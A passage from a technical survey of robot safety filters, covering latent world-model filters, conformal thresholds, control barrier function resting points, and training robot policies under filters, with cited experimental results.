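Their filter compares the latent state of the current image with that of the user's picture. The raw latent states did not measure similarity well, so the researchers trained another small network to emphasize the relevant features, such as where the objects are. During training, the filter treats random images from the recordings as the failure to avoid, so it learns to respond to many different pictures.

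A threshold δ sets how similar two images must be for the filter to count them as the same failure. Conformal prediction is used to calculate δ from labelled image pairs so that the filter recognises at least a chosen share of matching pairs, 90% in the main robot experiment. This guarantee covers only the image comparison. The filter also applies δ to a learned value function, whose errors have no bound.

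In a car simulation, the learned fallback kept the car safe for 92.4% of 250 truly safe starting states, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained for one fixed failure. On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the researchers replayed 30 recorded motions towards different forbidden regions, and the filter almost always kept the objects far enough away. Three filters trained for fixed regions did worse because they could not recognise a forbidden region that lay between two of the regions they were trained for.

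The method still needs labels. The researchers used the objects' positions in 300 recordings to teach the network what counts as similar. They also assume that the user's picture resembles images from the training data.

### Latent filters on a humanoid

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) applies a latent reachability filter to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The filter changes only the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and an existing walking controller moves the joints.

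Li trained versions of the filter that use a camera, a laser scanner or both, and tested them in a simulated room with one or two bins in the way. With the version that uses both sensors, the robot reached its destination most often, collided least and stayed farthest from the bins. In a room without obstacles, all the filters left the robot's path almost unchanged.

Li had to fine-tune the filters on recordings from physical demonstrations before using them on the real robot. The filter ran on an external computer, and the only obstacle was a bin with a radius of about 25 cm. These tests show that the method can work on a humanoid, but a stationary bin is easy to see.

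### What the latent state leaves out

The main objection to latent filters is that they must treat a safe situation and a dangerous one alike if both produce the same latent state z. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with two hidden quantities on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An ordinary camera shows little about temperature. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials when its filter was trained with both an ordinary and a thermal camera, but in only 3 of 20 when the filter was trained with the ordinary camera alone. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call this an estimation gap, because the images do not show whether the system is already in danger.

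In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera can show a spill once it happens but not whether one is coming, which the researchers call a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

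The researchers propose a test for each gap. For estimation gaps, they calculate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label Y an observation X removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A value of 0 means that the observation gives no information about Y, and 1 means that it determines Y completely. Training a simple classifier on the encoder's output gives an estimated lower bound on this value. For the wax, the estimate was 0.22 with the ordinary camera and 0.80 with the thermal camera. Accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because a classifier can score well by calling almost everything safe.

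To measure prediction gaps, the researchers gave the world model three time steps of a recording, had it predict the next 16 without new observations, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. When the camera-only model and the model with an extra sensor disagreed, the one with the sensor was right about 94% of the time for the wax and 75% for the rice. The camera-only wax model often predicted overheating even after the arm had lifted the pan, which may explain why its filter didn't learn to lift the pan.

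### Two partial remedies

The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor to the robot. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy also looked for remedies that need only an ordinary camera after training.

For the wax task, the world model was trained to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera, because the model had learned that lifting cools the wax. But the filter could not measure the wax's temperature directly. Its camera images removed only about 15% of the uncertainty about the temperature, and it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

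For the rice, they kept the model and made the filter stricter. They recorded the predicted spill probability for 50 motions that did end in a spill, then used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should let through at most 12% of such motions. If the prediction for a new spill is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the recorded ones, a threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 misses that spill with probability 6/51, or just under 12%.

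The threshold was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. With a full bottle, each filter let the robot spill in 7 of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Because it had less information, the camera-only filter needed a stricter threshold to be as safe as the other, and so it blocked far more harmless actions.

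This guarantee is statistical and assumes that new trials resemble the recorded ones. With a 12% chance of missing a dangerous action, it is far weaker than the worst-case guarantees in earlier sections.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A world model can also be wrong because its training data included nothing like the current situation. It may then predict a safe outcome for an action that leads to an accident. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy addressed this in 2025 with a filter that accounts for the world model's uncertainty. The filter treats unfamiliar states as failures, so it steers the robot away from them as well as from known dangers. One way to detect such states is to measure disagreement between several networks trained on the same data, as described earlier.

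Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe doesn't solve the problem of quantities that images don't show. A full bottle and an empty one look the same, and the training data contain plenty of both, so neither looks unfamiliar. This approach also makes the filter refuse harmless actions that are new.

### Measuring the caution a latent state forces

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) presents a way to measure how many safe actions a filter must block because it relies on a latent state. The method groups recorded actions with known outcomes into cells, so that each cell holds similar actions taken in similar latent states. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block an unsafe action only by blocking every action in that cell.

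The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. Suppose the recordings contain 100 safe actions and 60 of them share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that refuses every unsafe action must also refuse those 60. This count proves that the overlap, here 60%, is the lowest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse.

The researchers tested three filters on a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a block, which was in a different place each time. The first filter used the latent state of a world model whose encoder received images showing the block but was not specifically trained to retain information about it. The second used a world model that was also trained to predict the safety labels. The third had its own encoder, trained only on the safety labels. The researchers set each filter's threshold to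 accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted | Accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

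Mootz and colleagues tested whether each latent state kept information about the block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The filter with its own encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

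The fifth column shows a weakness of statistical guarantees. The first filter met its 2% target for missed dangers overall, but most dangers involved walls, and it missed about 15% of those caused by the block. The guarantee also holds only for random actions like those recorded, and a planner proposes different ones.

With no filter, the planner also reached the goal in 72% of the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut it off. But over all 150 episodes, the ball hit a wall in 37% and the block in 11%. The separate safety encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%.

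The overlap is an exact minimum only for filters that make one decision per cell. The trained filters can distinguish states within a cell, which is why the first one refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%. So far, the comparison covers one maze and one world model.

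A stronger guarantee would have to carry over from the latent state to the physical one. Mootz and colleagues cite a proof by Lutkus and colleagues that a latent barrier keeps the real system safe if it includes a margin proportional to the error in the predicted latent dynamics. Earlier work by Mootz and others showed that the barrier needs a second margin, for how much safety can differ between physical states that share a latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true physical state, which a camera-based filter doesn't have.

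## What does filtering cost in task performance?

A safety filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. A perfect filter doesn't reduce the performance of the best safe policy. It may greatly reduce the performance of other policies, because it makes the smallest change that keeps each action safe, and a different safe change would often reduce performance less.

### A robot stuck behind a pillar

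Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly. A round pillar of radius 1 m stands between the robot and its goal, with the pillar's centre 3 m from the goal. The policy always steers the robot straight towards the goal, at 1 m/s for each metre of remaining distance. The barrier h is the robot's distance from the pillar's surface, and α(h) = 5h.

If the robot starts 6 m from the goal, with the pillar directly between them, the filter starts slowing it 1 m from the pillar's surface. The robot then creeps towards the surface, where the policy still commands 4 m/s towards the goal. That velocity points straight at the pillar, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stands still. Moving sideways at 1 m/s would also be safe, but it would change the command by about 4.1 m/s, while stopping changes it by 4 m/s.

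An unwanted resting point is a state, other than the goal, at which the filtered system stops moving. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact condition for one when the actuators have no limits. Let F(x) be the motion under the unfiltered policy, and let B(x) describe how the action changes the motion, as before. Then x is an unwanted resting point if and only if

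h(x) = 0 and F(x) = −λ B Bᵀ∇h for some λ > 0.

If the system comes to rest while the filter is correcting an action, the policy's motion is exactly opposite to the direction in which the filter corrects. h must also be zero at that point. This is because ḣ equals −α(h) while the filter is correcting, and ḣ is zero at rest, so α(h) is zero and so is h. Choosing a different gain, or a different formula for the same safe set, does not remove the resting point.

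### When a resting point attracts

In this example, a robot that is slightly off the line escapes. At the surface, the filter leaves only the part of the velocity that runs along it. If φ is the robot's angle from the line, measured at the pillar's centre, then

φ̇ = 3 sin φ.

The angle grows, so the robot slides around the pillar. Even if the robot starts only 1 mm off the line, the filter stops affecting it after about 2.6 seconds. Such a resting point is a saddle, which attracts the robot along one direction and repels it along another.

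Now suppose the policy corrects sideways errors five times as strongly as it closes the remaining distance. Without the pillar, this policy works well, lining the robot up with the goal and then driving it forward. With the pillar and the filter,

φ̇ = sin φ (3 − 4 cos φ),

which is negative for positive angles below about 41°. A robot that touches this part of the surface slides back to the middle and stays there. Starting 2 m to the side does not help, because the policy lines the robot up with the pillar on the way. This resting point is attracting, meaning that the system returns to it from every nearby state.

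The new policy also creates two saddles, at 41° on either side. This fits a general result by Mestres and colleagues. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, if every resting point is either attracting or a saddle, there is always one more saddle than attracting points. At least one saddle is therefore unavoidable, and the best a designer can do is avoid creating more.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that attracting points can appear even with linear dynamics and one convex obstacle. Their quadratic program also included a condition that pulls the system towards its goal, and programs of this kind can create resting points inside the safe set as well as on its edge. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) changes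 the program to eliminate all the interior resting points and some of those on the edge.

A filtered system can also circle forever without reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues prove that a large enough gain prevents this in two dimensions. In three dimensions, they construct an example with a ball-shaped obstacle where an orbit on its surface persists at any gain.

### Training the resting points away

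The policy determines which resting points attract the system, so changing the policy can help. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear policy together with two filter settings: the gain and the weights on changes to different parts of the action. The weights can make the smallest correction push the robot sideways as well as backwards.

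The method simulates the filtered robot from 512 starting points at a time. It penalises the squared distance from the goal during and at the end of each run, and adjusts both the policy and the filter to reduce this penalty. Throughout training, the policy remains one that would reach the goal if there were no obstacles.

They tested the method on a simulated point that could set its velocity directly:

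- Inside a disk-shaped safe set, the initial policy had two unwanted resting points, one of them attracting. None appeared after training.
- With one round obstacle outside the goal, the initial policy had an attracting point. After training, every simulated run reached the goal, and the one remaining resting point appeared to be unstable.
- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the initial policy had three attracting points. After training, all the remaining resting points were unstable, and every sampled run reached the goal.

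These problems are small and use linear policies. The method also requires changing the policy, which the designer of a filter for a black box cannot do.

### Interventions lead to unfamiliar states

A learned policy can fail even where there is no resting point. A policy that imitates demonstrations has learned what to do only in states like those demonstrated. When the filter pushes the robot off the usual path, the policy may propose useless actions, which lead to still less familiar states. This probably caused the drop in completed long tasks with AEGIS.

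Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested whether more varied demonstrations help. A real robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. The first 50 were the same in every case, and the other 150 were of one of three kinds:

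- Ordinary demonstrations took the direct path, with obstacles nearby but not in the way.
- Varied demonstrations took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way.
- Avoidance demonstrations went over or around an obstacle that blocked the path.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, with 20 runs per entry.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, GR00T |
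|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With ordinary demonstrations, the filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 completed only one run in 20 on each task. The varied demonstrations recovered most of the loss, even though none showed an obstacle being avoided. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement came from its variety. In a separate test on the sponge task, success also rose as the demonstrations covered more ways around the obstacle.

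The filter was still necessary with better demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 collided in 20% of sponge runs after varied training and 35% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures rose to 50% and 65%.

Huang and colleagues prove that extra demonstrations improve coverage if they resemble filtered runs more closely than ordinary demonstrations do. The proof assumes that the states visited under the filter are fixed, but retraining the policy changes them, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

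Another filter only brakes along the policy's intended path. This keeps the robot in familiar states, but cannot get it past an obstacle that blocks the path.

### The theorem on learning under a filter

In reinforcement learning, a policy can train with the filter running, so that it learns from the states the filter leads to. The theorem by Oh and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows that such training can still reach the best safe performance. In the theorem, the policy maximises its average reward, but safety must hold for every possible outcome.

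The proof compares two equations. Let φ(x, u) be the action the filter applies when the policy proposes u. Let r be the reward for one step, x′ the next state, and γ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The best achievable score in the filtered world, J, satisfies

J(x) = max over u in U of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[J(x′)] },

where E denotes the average over random outcomes. For a policy that must choose safe actions by itself, the best score satisfies

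J(x) = max over u in U_safe(x) of { r(x, u) + γ E[J(x′)] }.

A perfect filter applies only actions in U_safe(x) and leaves safe actions unchanged. So as u ranges over all allowed actions, φ(x, u) ranges over exactly the safe ones, and the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best scores are equal in every state of the maximal safe set.

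The theorem also implies that a learning algorithm proven to converge on ordinary problems of this type converges in the filtered world. It does not establish convergence for algorithms without such a proof, or how long training takes.

### What happens when the filter is not perfect?

Real filters use safe sets smaller than the maximal one. The same proof works for a smaller set S if the filter accepts every action that keeps the state in S, but training then approaches only the best performance among policies that never leave S. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that took the motorway exit because they could not find a safe gap to merge into traffic. If every merge would take the car outside S, training with the filter cannot produce a policy that merges.

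A barrier filter also rejects some actions that would keep the state in S, because it limits how fast the state can approach the boundary of S. In the earlier task of stopping at a wall 40 m away, a policy could finish in 5.7 seconds under the perfect filter. With the barrier p − v²/10 and a gain of 1, the spare distance cannot fall below 40e^{−t}, so no policy can even get within 10 cm of the wall in less than 6 seconds.

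Some filters also violate the premise that their output depends only on the current state and the proposed action. When a predictive filter replays a stored plan, its output depends on earlier calculations too, and a filter that keeps learning changes over time.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a test where the best safe score can be calculated. A point on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward was highest outside that range. The optimal safe controller scored −219.37, and a policy trained under a barrier filter built from the exact solution scored −219.40. A policy trained under a cautious filter that ignored the limit on acceleration scored −241.39. Loosening that filter raised the score to −187.46, but every run that could have been kept safe was unsafe.

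Oh and colleagues tested learned filters on a simulated car with two driven wheels. The car had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. One filter checked a learned value function. The other simulated a learned fallback for up to 100 steps and accepted an action only if the car could slow almost to a stop.

The simulating filter had no safety violations during training in either task, across five repetitions. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning or a method that limits the average number of violations. Final scores with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circling task, the policy learned fastest under the simulating filter, probably because it spent less time on actions that would have led to hitting the wall.

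The violation count covers only the task policy's training. Training the fallback took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policy, so a robot without a good simulator could not use this method to avoid failures altogether.

### When the filter hides the policy's mistakes

Training under a filter can also hide differences between the policy's proposed actions, a problem the theorem does not address. At the edge of the maximal safe set in the wall example, the filter replaces every proposal with full braking. Proposing to coast and proposing full acceleration then lead to the same next state and reward, so the policy cannot learn from these outcomes that coasting is closer to the right action.

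Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare two ways of training with a filter that picks the nearest safe action. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the learning algorithm learns its effects from experience. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action changes the filtered action.

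In theory, both approaches have the same best score. In the first, an accurate value estimate is the same for all proposed actions that the filter maps to one action. In the second, the gradient is zero in the direction of the filter's correction. The second approach suffered more in the experiments, perhaps because the first approach's learned estimates are rarely exactly equal across those proposed actions.

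The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w ‖u_prop − u‖²,

where u is the action the filter applies and w sets the strength. A proposal far from the safe actions now scores worse than one close to them. In principle the penalty does not lower the best score, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the filtered action itself. A neural network that cannot do this exactly may learn to keep farther from the edge than necessary. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including experiments on a real quadrotor, in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than constant ones or none. With suitable remedies, the second approach matched or outperformed the first in a range of tasks.

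If interventions slow a policy down, it can also learn to avoid them without being penalized for them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies for a competitive game with the same filter they will use after training, and describes the result as learning to cooperate with the filter.

### When no action is safe

A hard shove can put a robot in a state where it cannot avoid violating a safety constraint. A filter that looks for the nearest safe action then finds none. Zhang and colleagues designed FAITH for this case and for robots with so many joints that searching for a safe action at every step would take too long.

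FAITH learns a function H(x, u), the worst future harm if the robot takes action u and does its best afterwards. It is zero or less if the robot can stay safe. A second network serves as the filter, and training adjusts its output u to minimise

‖u − u_prop‖² + λ max{ 0, H(x, u) + δ },

where δ is a safety margin and λ is a large weight. If some action satisfies the margin, the second term can be zero, and the filter changes the proposal only as much as it needs to. If none does, the second term dominates and the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. With D as the largest distance between two allowed actions, the predicted harm is then at most D²/λ above the minimum. Any larger excess would cost more than switching to the least harmful action, which changes the proposal by at most D. This bound ignores errors in both networks.

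In the wall example, if harm means the speed of impact, such a filter should brake fully when a crash is unavoidable.

In the main test, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints had to follow walking commands without entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. The table shows results from 4,096 runs. The barrier filters treated the robot as a point whose velocity they could set directly.

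| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Reward, walking | Safe runs, after a push | Reward, after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

While walking, the robot kept 97% of its unfiltered reward with FAITH. It kept nearly as much with the barrier filter at a gain of 1, but had about 12 unsafe runs, compared with 2 for FAITH. The difference between the filters was clearer after a push. With FAITH, the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area, losing much of its reward. In the runs where every method failed, the robot intruded into the area least on average with FAITH, though only slightly less than with the best barrier filter.

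Zhang and colleagues also showed both behaviours on a real G1, with boxes marking the protected area. They collected no statistics from these hardware tests and say that learning errors rule out a formal guarantee.

### Should the policy and the filter be trained together?

The main argument for keeping the filter and policy separate is that one filter can then protect any policy. If the filter learns from data that a policy produces, its quality may depend on that policy. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this on a simulated car. When the policy trained without the filter's corrections, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%, possibly because the policy's many unsafe proposals made the filter harder to train.

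One reason to train the policy and filter together is that a policy trained without the filter can lose most of the reward the filter allows. In the same test, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the policy had not trained with the filter. Another reason is that changing the filter's gain cannot remove the resting points behind obstacles.

Most of the benefit seems to come from adapting the policy, which does not require changing the filter. When Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy under it, the reward was 18.5, within the variation between repetitions, and every run was safe. This keeps the filter independent while letting the policy learn from the filter's corrections. Chen and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they changed the policy and the filter together and did not test each change separately.

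Neither kind of training is possible when the policy is a human driver or a model that its owner cannot retrain. The designer can then only improve the filter, by enlarging its safe set or by letting it choose among several manoeuvres, as the parking filter described earlier does.
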